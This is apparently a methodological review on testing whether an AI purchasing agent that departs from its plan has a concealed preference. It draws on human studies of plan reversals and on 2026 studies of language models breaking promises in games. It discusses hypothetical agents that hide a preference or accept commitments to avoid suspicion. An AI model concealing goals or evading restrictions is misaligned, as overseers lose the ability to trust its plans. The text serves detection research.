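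The margin needs a justification that does not depend on the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare a group of eight models because the gap between that group and the next was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. For the purchasing agent, cost is a natural basis for the margin. An unprompted order from B costs 11 more on average than one from A, so 5 extra deviations in 100 runs would add 0.55 to the average cost of an order.

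A difference can be detectable but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used an equivalence margin of 10 points to compare models' performance in the two languages. The tests detected a difference of at most 4.8 points for four of the twelve models, so all twelve counted as performing equivalently in both languages. An experimenter with enough runs will almost always find that acting differs at least slightly from restating a plan.

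### Fixing the analysis in advance

The experimenter should fix the deviation rule, the number of histories and runs, the comparisons and the margin before seeing any orders. Five conditions allow ten pairwise comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the conditions did not differ, at least one comparison would still have a 40 percent chance of appearing significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. NOLLI uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence from each test when there are several.

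How researchers choose the scenario is a less obvious source of error. Järviniemi and colleagues describe one such error, which they call circular analysis. Researchers see no bad behaviour in a scenario that threatens a model, so they revise the scenario until some appears. They then remove the threat and see less bad behaviour. The behaviour in the revised scenario was partly luck, so it would probably have become rarer even if the threat had stayed.

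The same thing could happen with the purchasing agent. Suppose its true deviation rate is 10 percent under each of 20 versions of the instructions, and the experimenter runs each version 20 times. The version with the most deviations will typically show about 5, or 25 percent. If the experimenter keeps that version, adds the news about B's sales target and sees 10 percent, the news will appear to have reduced the agent's interest in B. To prevent this, the experimenter can discard the trial runs and collect new ones both with and without the news. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested revisions of their scenarios on random combinations of conditions, to avoid tuning a scenario to the condition they expected to produce the behaviour.

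The experimenter should test the whole procedure on cases with known answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, which should show no drift. Kaplan's earlier method, which it adapts, also used controls with a known effect. For the purchasing agent, the experimenter can split the nothing-new runs at random and check that the analysis finds no difference between the halves. Instructing the agent to buy at the highest price should produce a large difference.

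### Checking for forgetting, misreading and error

Statistics can show that Y deviates more than chance would explain, but not whether Y is incompetent. The public summary of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists three causes of failure that can look alike from outside: the agent has the wrong objective, misunderstands its situation, or can't work out the right actions. Four checks test for the last two causes and for forgetting. The experimenter should run them on separate copies of the agent, saved just before the order, because a question about the plan may remind the agent of it.

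Asking "What did you plan to order?" tests recall. If nearly all copies answer "A", the plan is still available, but the agent may not be using it. The same study found this neglect in gpt-oss-20b when the model couldn't see most of a grid but had a record of its past moves. It moved towards dead ends it had already found, and its reasoning almost never mentioned those moves. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also returned to dead ends it had already found. The experimenter should therefore also remind some copies of the plan just before they order. If Y's deviation rate then falls from 40 percent to 5 percent, forgetting or neglect was probably responsible, although the reminder may also work as an instruction.

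The experimenter tests comprehension by asking what B quoted and which supplier is cheaper. A single answer may understate the agent's comprehension. When Okcu and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b whether a key lay next to it in a given direction, its most probable answer was right 67 percent of the time, while the most common of ten sampled answers was right 97 percent of the time.

If the experimenter states the correct belief, the agent doesn't have to infer it. When there is no new information, the experimenter can add: "B's average price, given the odds, is 111. A's price is 100." If Y then orders from B in about 5 percent of runs, it had probably miscalculated. If it still does so in about 40 percent, miscalculation is no longer a good explanation. The experimenter could also give X the same statement as a control, because it should make little difference to an agent that already knew.

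Finally, the agent may choose correctly but fail to carry out its choice, for example by selecting the wrong line of a form. The experimenter can measure how often this happens by telling the agent to order from A and counting the orders that go to B. If 10 of 200 do, that supports the 5 percent error rate in the likelihood calculation. Orders from B need the same test, because an agent that stays with A at a quote of 90 may have chosen to switch but been unable to complete B's form.

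If histories in which the copies fail a check are discarded separately in each condition, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, because a message can affect both how well the agent understands and what it orders. It is safer to report the result with and without those histories.

### Keeping the difficulty the same

An agent makes more mistakes on harder problems, so a condition may have a high deviation rate only because it is harder. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gpt-oss-20b had to take the shortest route to a goal on grids with walls. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97 percent on 7-by-7 grids to 79 percent on 15-by-15 grids, a drop that could occur without any change in its goal. In the purchasing example, errors should be more common after provisional quotes because, unlike exact quotes,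 they require a calculation with probabilities.

The study also reflected the grids, rotated them, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal, all of which preserve difficulty. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how often the agent reached the goal or moved optimally. The study concludes that relevant features of the task drive the agent's behaviour, not incidental ones. The small effects support this, but the study did not test whether they fell within a margin set in advance, so the evidence is weaker than an equivalence test would give.

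For the purchasing agent, a comparable change is to swap the suppliers' names. B now charges exactly 100, and A charges 90 or 120 with the original odds. The calculation is the same, but a cost-minimiser should now plan to buy from B. If Y plans to buy from B but often orders from A, it favours the supplier with the uncertain price, not B. If its unprompted deviations disappear, a preference for B becomes more plausible.

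Mistakes can also have a consistent direction without serving an alternative goal. Another version of the grid had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. Random moves would also often bring the agent closer to the key, so the 75 percent overstates the attraction. Still, the key may have distracted the agent because keys usually matter in such games. An eye-catching offer from B could also distract an agent.

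### The belief-action gap

An action can turn out badly because the agent lacked information or because it chose poorly given what it believed. Okcu and colleagues separate these in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* by splitting expected regret, the value an agent can expect to lose compared with always knowing the true state and choosing the best action for it. If V(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and E is an average over the agent's beliefs about the state, an agent that takes action a has

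- a belief-action gap R = maxₓ E[V(s, x)] − E[V(s, a)], where x ranges over the possible actions;
- a value of perfect information I = E[maxₓ V(s, x)] − maxₓ E[V(s, x)];
- an expected regret of R + I.

The gap is the loss from not taking the action that looks best given the agent's beliefs. The value of perfect information is the loss that remains even if it does take that action. In the purchasing example, with the stated goal, both are amounts of money:

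| Situation and order | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, orders from A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing new, orders from B | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| "Low", right 80% of the time, orders from B | 1.1 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Exact quote of 120, orders from B | 20 | 0 | 20 |

After the 80 percent quote, most of the expected regret comes from uncertainty, and ordering from B is only slightly inconsistent with seeking the lowest cost. After the exact quote of 120, all of the expected regret comes from the choice to order from B.

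Okcu and colleagues estimated these quantities for gpt-oss-20b in their grid experiment, using 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read facts such as the agent's position from the model's internal activity. They inferred the values from the model's choices. They then compared the action the model gave when forced to answer immediately with the one it gave after reasoning.

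After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Expected regret therefore fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The actions fitted the estimated beliefs better after reasoning, although those beliefs were less precise.

Changes in the model's beliefs explained little of how its preferred action changed as it reasoned. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door at successive points in its reasoning. The preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The preferred action changed from a good one to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. The questions were mostly easy for the model and did not cover which route was shortest, so the researchers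 could have missed a change of belief about the route.

In the decisions whose reasoning the researchers tracked, the model's preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, although the grid stayed the same. The purchasing agent may likewise depart from its plan because it has thought further, without having learned anything or having another goal. The experimenter can test this by letting some copies reason at length before they plan. Extra text may also change the agent's choice, since a neutral sentence added to the model's reasoning changed its preferred action in 9.6 percent of cases. This is another reason to include an irrelevant notice.

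The estimates of the gap have serious limits. After reasoning, the position probe identified the exact cell in only 13 percent of test cases, and the inferred values predicted only 45 percent of the model's actions. A poor estimate of either the position or the values could create a false gap or hide a real one. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall may come from differences between the two fits. They stress that a probe shows what someone can read from the model's activity, not what the model believes or uses, and that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

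The earlier grid study gives a reason to be cautious about probes. It reconstructed the agent's picture of each grid from its internal activity and found that many bad moves, 74 percent on 11-by-11 grids, would have been good if that picture were accurate. This suggests the agent had often misunderstood the grid. But moves that were bad on the reconstructed grid were usually good on the real one (87 percent of them on the smallest grids), so the agent apparently had information that the reconstruction missed.

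Inferring an agent's values from its actions also makes an alternative goal harder to detect. If Y values a sale to B at 15, it counts an unprompted order from B that costs 111 as costing 96. That is less than A's 100, so Y's belief-action gap is zero. Measured against the lowest cost, the gap is 11. A small gap under inferred values shows that the agent acts consistently, but the agent may still be pursuing a goal other than the one it stated.

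### What would the same run have done?

Comparing conditions shows how a message changes the rate of orders, but a manager may want to know whether it changed one particular order. For example, if Y ordered from B at a quote of 90, would Y have ordered from B in that same run without the quote?

Y orders from B in 96 percent of runs when the quote is 90 and in 40 percent when it receives no new information. Without the quote, 40 of every 100 runs would have chosen B and 60 would have chosen A. At most 40 of the 96 orders from B would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 56 depended on the quote, and at most 60 did. The quote made the difference in between 58 and 63 percent of these orders, but we can't tell which ones from the rates.

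A more detailed answer has to hold a run's random choices fixed and ask what they would have produced in another situation. Earlier methods did this for individual tokens. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how that can fail. An agent in a text game sees a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene, a lion approaches and option 2 is to face it. A token-level method makes facing the lion more probable because the agent picked "2" before, even though that choice was cautious.

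Their method compares actions by meaning. It labels the observed action, here as cautious, and works in three steps:

1. Infer which random factors could have led to a cautious action in the bear scene.
2. Apply them to the lion scene to find how probable a cautious action is there.
3. Divide that probability among the cautious options, according to how likely the model was to choose each.

In one test, Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2-XL, a small older model, to write biographies of women instead of men, and asked what each biography would have been. The most probable profession changed in 4 percent of cases with their method and 40 percent with the token-level method. This shows that their method preserves the labelled meaning, as intended, but not that it recovers what the model would really have written. They note that the method requires many samples and that a suitable label may be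 hard to define.

For the purchasing agent, labelling actions by meaning is useful even without the three steps. "Supplier 2" may be B in one copy and A in another, and an email asking B to reserve the part may amount to an order. The experimenter can compare branches that use different words by labelling each action as ordering from A, ordering from B, asking for information or waiting. A label such as "favours B" would be a mistake, because the method would treat a sensible order at 90 as a sign of favouritism and raise the estimated probability of favouritism at 120, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out. With a saved transcript, the experimenter can send the quote of 120 and see how often the agent orders from B.

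## Do people who abandon plans without new information have different goals?

If an agent orders from B unprompted more often than its baseline inconsistency would explain, and separate checks have ruled out forgetting, misreading and miscalculation, a concealed preference for B looks likely. This inference assumes that an agent with a fixed goal and no relevant news would keep to its plan. Experiments on people test that assumption. Researchers can tell participants the exact odds, pay them according to the results and record their plans. Many participants still abandon their plans, even though they have little reason to hide what they want.

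### When an expected result changes the next choice

*Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point* (Barkan and Busemeyer, 2003) reports an experiment in which participants had to play one gamble and could then take or refuse a second. They planned whether to take the second gamble before playing the first, and chose again after seeing the first gamble's result. Some who had planned to take the second gamble if they won the first refused it after winning. *Framing reference points*, by Barkan, Danziger and colleagues, describes the opposite pattern after losses, when people accept a gamble they had planned to reject. The result itself gave people no reason to change their choice, because they had already planned for that result.

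The usual explanation involves a reference point, the level from which a person counts gains and losses. Suppose someone values a gain at the square root of its size and a loss at minus the square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The second gamble offers an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100. Judged by itself, it is worth

½√110 − ½√100 = 0.24,

which is more than nothing, so the person plans to take it. Then they win 110 on the first gamble and count that win together with the second. Refusing leaves them 110 ahead, which they value at 10.5. Taking the gamble leaves them either 220 or 10 ahead, with an average value of 9.0, so they refuse.

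A loss has the opposite effect. If the second gamble offers a win of 100 or a loss of 110, the person plans to refuse it. After losing 110 on the first gamble, they value their position at −10.5. Playing again would leave them 10 or 220 behind, with an average value of −9.0, so they play. The odds, the prizes and the square-root rule stay the same, and only the starting point from which the person counts has changed.

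A mistaken belief could produce the same reversals, since someone who has just won may think that a loss is due. Barkan and Busemeyer therefore compared a model in which experience shifts the reference point with one in which it changes the perceived odds, and the reference-point model fitted the choices better. Similarly, if the purchasing agent abandons its plan after an irrelevant message but still puts the chance that B is cheap at 0.3, a changed belief about the price is a less likely explanation.

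Expectations can also serve as a reference point. In the model in Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, people dislike bad news about their future spending more than they like good news, and news about the immediate future can affect them most. They may spend more now than their best committed plan allows, to give themselves a pleasant surprise.

### Planned, final and isolated choices

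*Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) compared how often people abandon their plans with how often they contradict themselves when nothing has changed. It reports five experiments with 208 students at Purdue and Indiana universities. In most of the experiments, the students played a computer game with four steps. At each step they could stop and take 4 cents or pay 1 cent to continue, with an 84 percent chance of surviving the step. About half of those who kept going reached the end, where they chose between a certain 50 cents and a gamble with equal chances of winning $1.20 and having to do a set of dull additions.

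The students made the last choice in three ways. They planned it at the start, made it when they reached the end, or made it without playing the earlier steps. They also made some choices twice, which gave the researchers a baseline.

Students who faced the same choice twice chose differently about 30 percent of the time. When their planned and final choices came from separate rounds, the two disagreed about 8 percentage points more often than this baseline, so most of the reversals were ordinary inconsistency. Final and isolated choices disagreed only 1 point more often than the baseline, which was not statistically significant. When students planned and chose within a single round, which made the plan easier to remember, the baseline fell to about 20 percent and the excess disagreement between planned and final choices fell to 5 points.

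The share of students who took the gamble also depended on when they chose:

| Experiments | Planned | Final | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue students, additions as the punishment | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana students, additions as the punishment | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana students, money only | 61% | 50% | 44% |

Busemeyer and colleagues explain this with a theory in which consequences get more attention as a choice approaches. If attention to a punishment grows faster than attention to a prize, a person plans to gamble and then backs out, as many Indiana students did. The theory predicted in advance that planned choices would differ from final and isolated choices, which would agree with each other. But it allows a change in either direction, so the difference between the universities is only a weak test of the theory.

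Waiting time does not explain the reversals. In the money-only experiment, the researchers withheld all payments until the end of the session, so every choice had the same average delay, but the reversals remained.

The students' final choices resembled isolated ones, and only their plans differed, so playing through the earlier steps probably did not change what they wanted. An experimenter can make the same comparison with the purchasing agent. If copies that planned to buy from A and copies that never made a plan both order from B in 40 percent of runs, the experimenter should look for the cause in how the agent plans rather than in what happened afterwards.

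### Planning to stop after losses

Traders depart from their plans with their own money at stake. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, where most trades were bets on exchange rates. The broker required traders to set a loss limit and a gain limit for every trade, and would close the trade automatically if it reached either one. Traders could change the limits later or close the trade themselves.

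Forty-six percent of traders usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, planning to accept a small loss or wait for a larger gain. Another 32 percent usually did the reverse, and 22 percent usually kept the broker's default of equal distances. Traders most often responded to a losing trade by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning trade by closing it before it reached the gain limit. After adjusting for borrowed money, the median trade opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points wider than its gain limit.

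Traders may have been responding to news about the currencies, so the researchers also ran an experiment with no news. They offered 295 people bets of 50 cents on a fair coin. One group could make a single bet. Another could make up to 26, deciding after each one whether to continue. A third could also make up to 26, but first had to set gain and loss limits that they could not change.

Of the people in the third group who chose to bet, 84 percent set a smaller loss limit than gain limit. The average limits were a $4.20 loss and a $7.99 gain. Their limits made them 12 percentage points more likely to continue beyond the third round after winning the first bet than after losing it. People who decided as they went along were 27 points less likely to continue after a first win than after a first loss. Heimer and colleagues published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, with the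 same main findings.

The groups contained different people, and more of them started betting when the limits were binding, so the groups might not have been comparable. The researchers checked this by assuming that everyone who stayed out of the second group would have planned to stop after losses, and removing the same number of such people from the third. The distributions of winnings still differed. In a further experiment, 149 participants set limits before learning whether the limits would be binding. Of those who reached a limit they could override, 80.7 percent kept betting.

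Heimer and colleagues find that prospect theory fits these results best. In this theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, become less sensitive as the amounts grow, and give small probabilities too much weight. The weighting alone can reverse a plan. This can happen in a simplified version with two bets of 1 if a person treats a probability of 1/4 as 0.30 and a probability of 1/2 as 0.42.

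- **Before the first bet.** Stopping after a loss and continuing after a win gives a 1/4 chance of winning 2 and a 1/2 chance of losing 1. The person values this at 0.30 × 2 − 0.42 × 1 = 0.18, so the plan is attractive. A single bet would be worth nothing to them.
- **After a win.** Stopping keeps 1. Continuing gives an even chance of 2 or nothing, worth 0.42 × 2 = 0.84, so the person stops.
- **After a loss.** Stopping means a certain loss of 1. Continuing gives an even chance of losing 2 or breaking even, worth −0.84, so the person continues.

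The person applies the same weights each time and reverses both parts of the plan. Diminishing sensitivity also contributes to these reversals. In this account, people count from their starting position throughout, whereas Barkan and colleagues describe people who leave earlier results out when they plan and include them when they choose. Neither account involves a new belief or a concealed goal, so the difficulty for the purchasing agent remains whichever is correct.

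### Wanting to be held to a plan

Some people seem to expect to deviate from their plans. In the coin experiment, 95 percent placed the first bet when their limits were binding, compared with 82 percent when they could decide as they went along. Someone who was sure of following their plan would gain nothing from binding limits, so the difference suggests that some people wanted protection from their own later choices. This is evidence that their plans were sincere, because a person who wrote "stop after a small loss" only to look prudent would prefer to be free to ignore that limit.

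Heimer and colleagues tested other explanations. Participants found the version with binding limits no simpler than the version without them. About 96 percent of people started betting with binding limits when told that no strategy could improve their average winnings, almost the same share as when they weren't told this.

People who don't ask for binding limits may be just as sincere as those who do. In the experiment with 149 people, participants were about as willing to start betting when they could override their limits as when they could not. Most of those who reached a limit they could override then ignored it, so participants had apparently trusted themselves too much.

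An experimenter could offer the purchasing agent a similar commitment by having a program carry out its plan. The plan should be contingent, such as "buy from B if it quotes below 100, and otherwise from A". A cost-minimiser would have good reason to refuse a commitment to buy from A whatever happens, because it would lose the chance to use an exact quote, and that chance is worth 3. An agent that secretly intends to buy from B at 110 would lose by accepting the contingent version, but it might accept anyway to avoid suspicion. Another agent might accept because someone suggested it. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. Refusal is more informative, but only if the plan covers everything the agent could reasonably expect to learn.

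### Money sooner or later

People can also change their plans as the consequences get closer. In *Revising Commitments* (Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012), researchers asked farmers in Malawi how much fertiliser they would use in the coming season, and 85 percent planned to use some. Eight months later, half said they had used less than they planned. The farmers may have run short of money, or they may have been present-biased, meaning that they gave extra weight to whatever was immediate, and both explanations are more likely than a hidden dislike of fertiliser.

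Suppose a person values anything that isn't immediate at 70 percent of its amount. Two months ahead, they compare receiving 100 on day 61 with receiving 130 on day 91. Both are in the future, so they value them at 70 and 91 and plan to wait for the 130. On day 61, the 100 is immediate and counts in full, while the 130 is still valued at 91. They now prefer the 100, although they knew both amounts and dates from the start.

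This kind of time inconsistency leads people to revise their plans, so researchers have looked for it in revisions, as Strack and Taubinsky note in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (2021). But people may also revise a plan because they have fallen ill, lost a harvest or had a request from a relative in the two months since they made it. Giné and colleagues tried to separate these causes in the Malawi experiment, the final version of which they published in the *Economic Journal* in 2018.

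The researchers asked 2,142 husbands and wives to divide 2,000 kwacha, roughly a month's wages, between an earlier and a later date. Each person used 20 beans, each worth 100 kwacha on the earlier date and more on the later one. Participants divided the money five times between the next day and 30 days later, and five times between day 61 and day 91, at rates of return from 10 to 100 percent. The researchers then returned unannounced to 661 people whose day-61 choice was going to be paid out, laid out the original division in beans, and let each person divide the money again at the same rate.

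Although their earlier choice was in front of them, 65 percent changed it. Of these, 52 percent moved money to the earlier date and 48 percent to the later one. The researchers acknowledge that people may have taken the visit itself as a sign that they were expected to change their choice. An agent that has to confirm its plan just before ordering could make the same inference.

Two results point to present bias:

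- People who had made present-biased choices at the first interview moved more money to the earlier date. Going from no such choices to all of them went with a shift of about 196 kwacha, or two beans.
- The researchers chose the day of the return visit at random, between 2 and 16 days before the first payment. People whose visit was due six days or fewer before payment moved about 108 kwacha more to the earlier date.

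Chance could have created the first result, because someone who happened to put few beans on day 61 would look present-biased and would also tend to put more there the next time. The researchers avoided this by measuring present bias only from choices that could not be revised. But the link disappeared among people who responded more strongly to the rate of return in the day-61 choices. For them, apparent present bias may reflect needs that vary with the season, such as needing to eat more during heavy farm work. The second result is better evidence of a causal effect because the dates were random.

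Present bias still explains only a small part of the revisions. It cannot account for the 48 percent that moved money later, and all the measured factors together explain about 5 percent of the variation. Some of the remaining variation was probably error. In 81 percent of comparisons at the first interview, participants kept at least as much for the later date when the return rose, against 57 percent for simulated people who chose at random. The design had no group that repeated the same choice immediately, so we can't subtract a baseline as Busemeyer and colleagues did.

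The study found little evidence that household shocks caused the revisions, but it could have missed a large effect. Only about 2 percent of the people had a death in the family between the two interviews. The estimated effect of a death is 62 kwacha towards the earlier date, with a 95% interval from about −340 to +460. Pressure from spouses had no clear effect either, and that estimate is more precise.

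### Telling a shifted preference from a concealed one

These experiments suggest that the purchasing agent might also sincerely plan to buy from A, learn nothing about prices, and then order from B because it weighs the same outcomes differently. On the strict definition used in expected-utility theory, its goal has not stayed fixed, since no single utility function explains both the plan and the order. But it had no preference for B when it planned, and it concealed nothing. Binding this agent to its plan would help it do what it set out to do, while an agent that already favoured B when it planned would have a reason to try to evade the restriction.

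Suppose the agent learns from a notice that an earlier, unrelated purchase went over budget and only 95 is left for the part. Neither supplier's price has changed, but buying from A at 100 is now certain to exceed the budget, while B has a 30 percent chance of costing 90. An agent that cares more about whether it goes over budget than by how much may gamble on B, much as traders hold on to a losing trade. The experimenter would record a residual deviation that looks like favouritism.

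The following tests give different results for agents with only one of these tendencies. As before, the agent with the concealed preference values a sale to B at 15.

| Test | Shifted reference point | Present bias | Concealed preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B quotes exactly 110, and both suppliers charge and deliver on the same day | Orders from A | Orders from A | Orders from B |
| An earlier purchase went over budget instead of under | More orders from the supplier with the uncertain price | No change | No change |
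| One supplier accepts payment a month later | No change | More orders from that supplier when payment is otherwise due at once | No change |
| The suppliers exchange prices and payment terms | Orders follow the uncertain price | Orders follow the later payment | Orders follow B |

The exact quote of 110 is the most useful because it removes both risk and differences in timing. Whatever reference point the agent uses to measure gains and losses, paying 110 is worse than paying 100 if price is all that matters. The budget test needs more care because an overrun might make the agent doubt its instructions or its price estimates.

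The company could also check for a shifted reference point by writing off the overrun and giving the agent a new budget. Heimer and colleagues describe conflicting findings on whether people take more or less risk after losing. The economist Alex Imas explains the conflict by whether the loss is final. People combine a paper loss with the next gamble and take more risk, but after a final loss they start counting afresh and take less. If the additional orders from B disappear after the write-off, a shifted reference point becomes a more likely explanation.

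Rewording the choice may also help. Heimer and colleagues let 160 people play the first coin bet, then asked for the most they were willing to win or lose in total. The available choices were the same as before, but whether they had won or lost, people now set gain limits two to three times as large as their loss limits, as people had when planning. The experimenter could similarly ask the purchasing agent, before it orders, to state the total it is willing to spend. If its orders then return to A, the framing was at least part of the cause, although the question might also remind the agent to save money.

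### What need not carry over to language models

The human experiments show that people can abandon a plan without relevant news and without having had another goal. They don't establish that any particular language model has a shifting reference point or present bias. A model trained on human writing may reproduce these patterns, but the experimenter has to test for them.

The rates are especially unlikely to carry over to AI agents. Students contradicted their own identical choices 20 to 30 percent of the time, partly because they could not remember what they had chosen. An agent can reread a plan that is in its transcript. The students also found additions unpleasant enough to serve as a punishment, and there is no reason to expect a program to respond to them the same way.

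The findings about time depend even more on human circumstances. The farmers lived through the weeks before payment and needed the money for food. An agent doesn't spend the money it handles, and it receives dates as text. Within seconds of the plan, the experimenter can tell one branch that payment is due tomorrow and another that it is due in 16 days. Any difference between the branches would be a response to the stated date, and it might come from imitating how people write about money rather than from impatience.

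Branching also removes some problems that limited studies of people. Busemeyer and colleagues lost many final choices because chance ended the game before the last stage. Heimer and colleagues had to worry about who chose to start betting.

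## What have experiments with language-model agents found?

Three experiments from 2026 used parts of the four-step design on language models, but none used all of it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned models a promise and varied what the other players in a game had announced. In *When Agents Lie*, by much the same group, agents wrote their own plans and announcements. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, either gave agents statistics about a hidden map or withheld them, and watched the agents replan.

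| Study | Plan record | What information varied | What the full design would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A promise that the researchers assigned | Every combination of announcements by the other players | A plan of the agent's own, and runs without announcements |
| *When Agents Lie* | A private plan and a public announcement, both by the agent | Whatever the other agents happened to announce | Control over the announcements, and many runs from one saved plan |
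| Huang and colleagues | A route or sequence of actions | Statistics about the map, given or withheld before planning | A change of information after the plan, and a suspected alternative goal |

### Which games give an agent a reason to switch?

The first two studies use the same six games. In each game, the players hear non-binding announcements and then choose simultaneously. The instructions tell the model to maximise its own payout. A switch between plan and action is belief-driven revision only if something the agent heard could change which choice pays best. The payoffs make this impossible in two of the games.

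| Game | The choice | Best choice if the others do what they announced | Can announcements justify a switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | Expensive | No |
| Public Goods | How many of 5 tokens to put in a shared pool | None | No |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to volunteer for a task that one person must do | Volunteer only if nobody else will | Yes |
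| El Farol Bar | Whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when less than half the group comes | Go only if it will stay below half | Yes |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to catch, from 0 to 5, in a lake that can collapse | As many as the lake still allows | Yes |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make, from 0 to 5, when the lowest effort sets the reward | Match the lowest announced effort | Yes |

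In Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish brings 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill. With three diners, the person who orders it pays only 2 of that 6, so ordering it leaves them 3 better off whatever the others order. In Public Goods, each token put in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, which are split among three players, so its owner gets back only half a token. In a single round, an agent that wants the highest payout should therefore order the expensive dish and contribute nothing. If it had promised the cheap dish, the announcements cannot be why it switched, because the expensive dish was already the better choice.

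In the other four games, an announcement can justify a switch if the agent believes it. Volunteering pays 0 in Volunteer's Dilemma. Holding back pays 1 if somebody else volunteers and costs 5 if nobody does. If p is the probability that somebody else will volunteer, holding back is worth

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

which is more than 0 only when p is above 5/6. An agent that hears another player offer to volunteer should hold back if it is 90 percent sure of that player and volunteer if it is 80 percent sure. The announcement works like supplier B's provisional quote, and its reliability matters just as much. El Farol Bar demands less trust. Going pays 10 if the bar is quiet and costs 5 if it is crowded, so going is better whenever the chance of a quiet bar exceeds 1/3.

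### Promises that the researchers assigned

Shi and colleagues used a single prompt to tell the model what it had publicly announced and what the others had announced, and to ask for its actual choice with a brief explanation. They tested nine models in groups of three, four and five players. Only one model in each group made a real choice, and the other players existed only as announcements in the prompt. The researchers asked each question five times and counted the most common answer as the model's decision. They assigned the promises so that every model would have the same opportunities to break one.

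On average, the models broke their promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios, less often than an agent that ignored its promise would. The scenario counts in the paper's appendix fit a design that pairs every possible promise equally often with everything the others might announce. Under that design, an agent that ignored its promise would keep it only by chance, breaking it 50 percent of the time in games with two options and 83.3 percent of the time in games with six. Since there are three games of each kind, its average would be 66.7 percent, whether it worked out the best choice or picked at random.

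GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7 percent of its promises at every group size. Outside Tragedy of the Commons, nearly all its broken promises raised its payout, so it seems to have worked out the best choice and ignored the promise. Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, broke only 29.4 percent. In Public Goods, it always contributed exactly what the researchers had assigned, although every token cost it money. The overall average is about 10 percentage points below the rate for an agent that ignores its promises, which suggests that an assigned promise influences most models a little, but not enough to make the promise reliable. Breaking a promise isn't evidence that a model has a different goal, since the researchers asked for the highest payout and never mentioned keeping promises.

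The two games in which announcements can't justify a switch are more revealing. GPT-5 chose the expensive dish in all 24 scenarios of Diner's Dilemma, as its stated goal requires. Llama-3.3-70B chose the cheap dish in 21 of them, including all 12 in which it had promised the expensive one, and each of those 21 choices lowered its payoff by at least 3. Neither the announcements nor the stated goal explains this. The model may have given weight to the group's bill, or it may have miscalculated its own payoff. Telling it the payoff from each dish, as in the earlier check for miscalculation, would help distinguish these explanations.

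In El Farol Bar with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its promise in every scenario, whatever the others had announced. Half of these reversals raised its payout and half lowered it. The best choice doesn't depend on the agent's own promise, so an agent that only maximised its payout would have broken half of its promises. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the model's five answers to the same question nearly always agreed. The model may have misunderstood how its own announcement affected the crowd, but a program that matched the answers to the wrong labels would produce the same figure. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reading the transcripts.

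Shi and colleagues also sorted broken promises by who gained, assuming that the other players did as they had announced. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.4 percent when its gain would harm the group. The researchers conclude that most models are less willing to profit at others' expense. If so, the models were giving some weight to the group, which is not part of the stated goal. But the chances to gain at the group's expense come mostly from Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, and the harmless ones from the other four games, so differences between the games could explain some of the gap.

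### What a vote over five answers hides

Taking the most common of five answers makes a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose the purchasing agent orders from B in 20 percent of runs when it has learned nothing new. B will win a vote of five runs only about 6 percent of the time, so a manager who saw only the votes would greatly underestimate the problem. A true rate of 40 percent becomes about 32 percent, and a rate of 80 percent becomes about 94 percent.

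All five answers were the same in 92.7 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in only 22.2 percent for Qwen3-30B. In another 21.6 percent of Qwen3-30B's scenarios, no answer appeared more than twice. The study broke ties by taking the smallest number, which is the more selfish choice in Public Goods. These figures are the study's closest measure of baseline inconsistency, and they suggest that some of the weaker models' broken promises were due to chance in sampling.

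The models' explanations also suggest that some of the choices counted as broken promises were errors. In one scenario of Tragedy of the Commons, Qwen3-30B had promised to catch no fish. It argued for keeping the promise and concluded that 0 was the best catch, but its recorded choice was 5. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 promised to catch 2 and then caught none, explaining that this would guarantee it "a non-zero outcome", although catching nothing guarantees a payout of zero.

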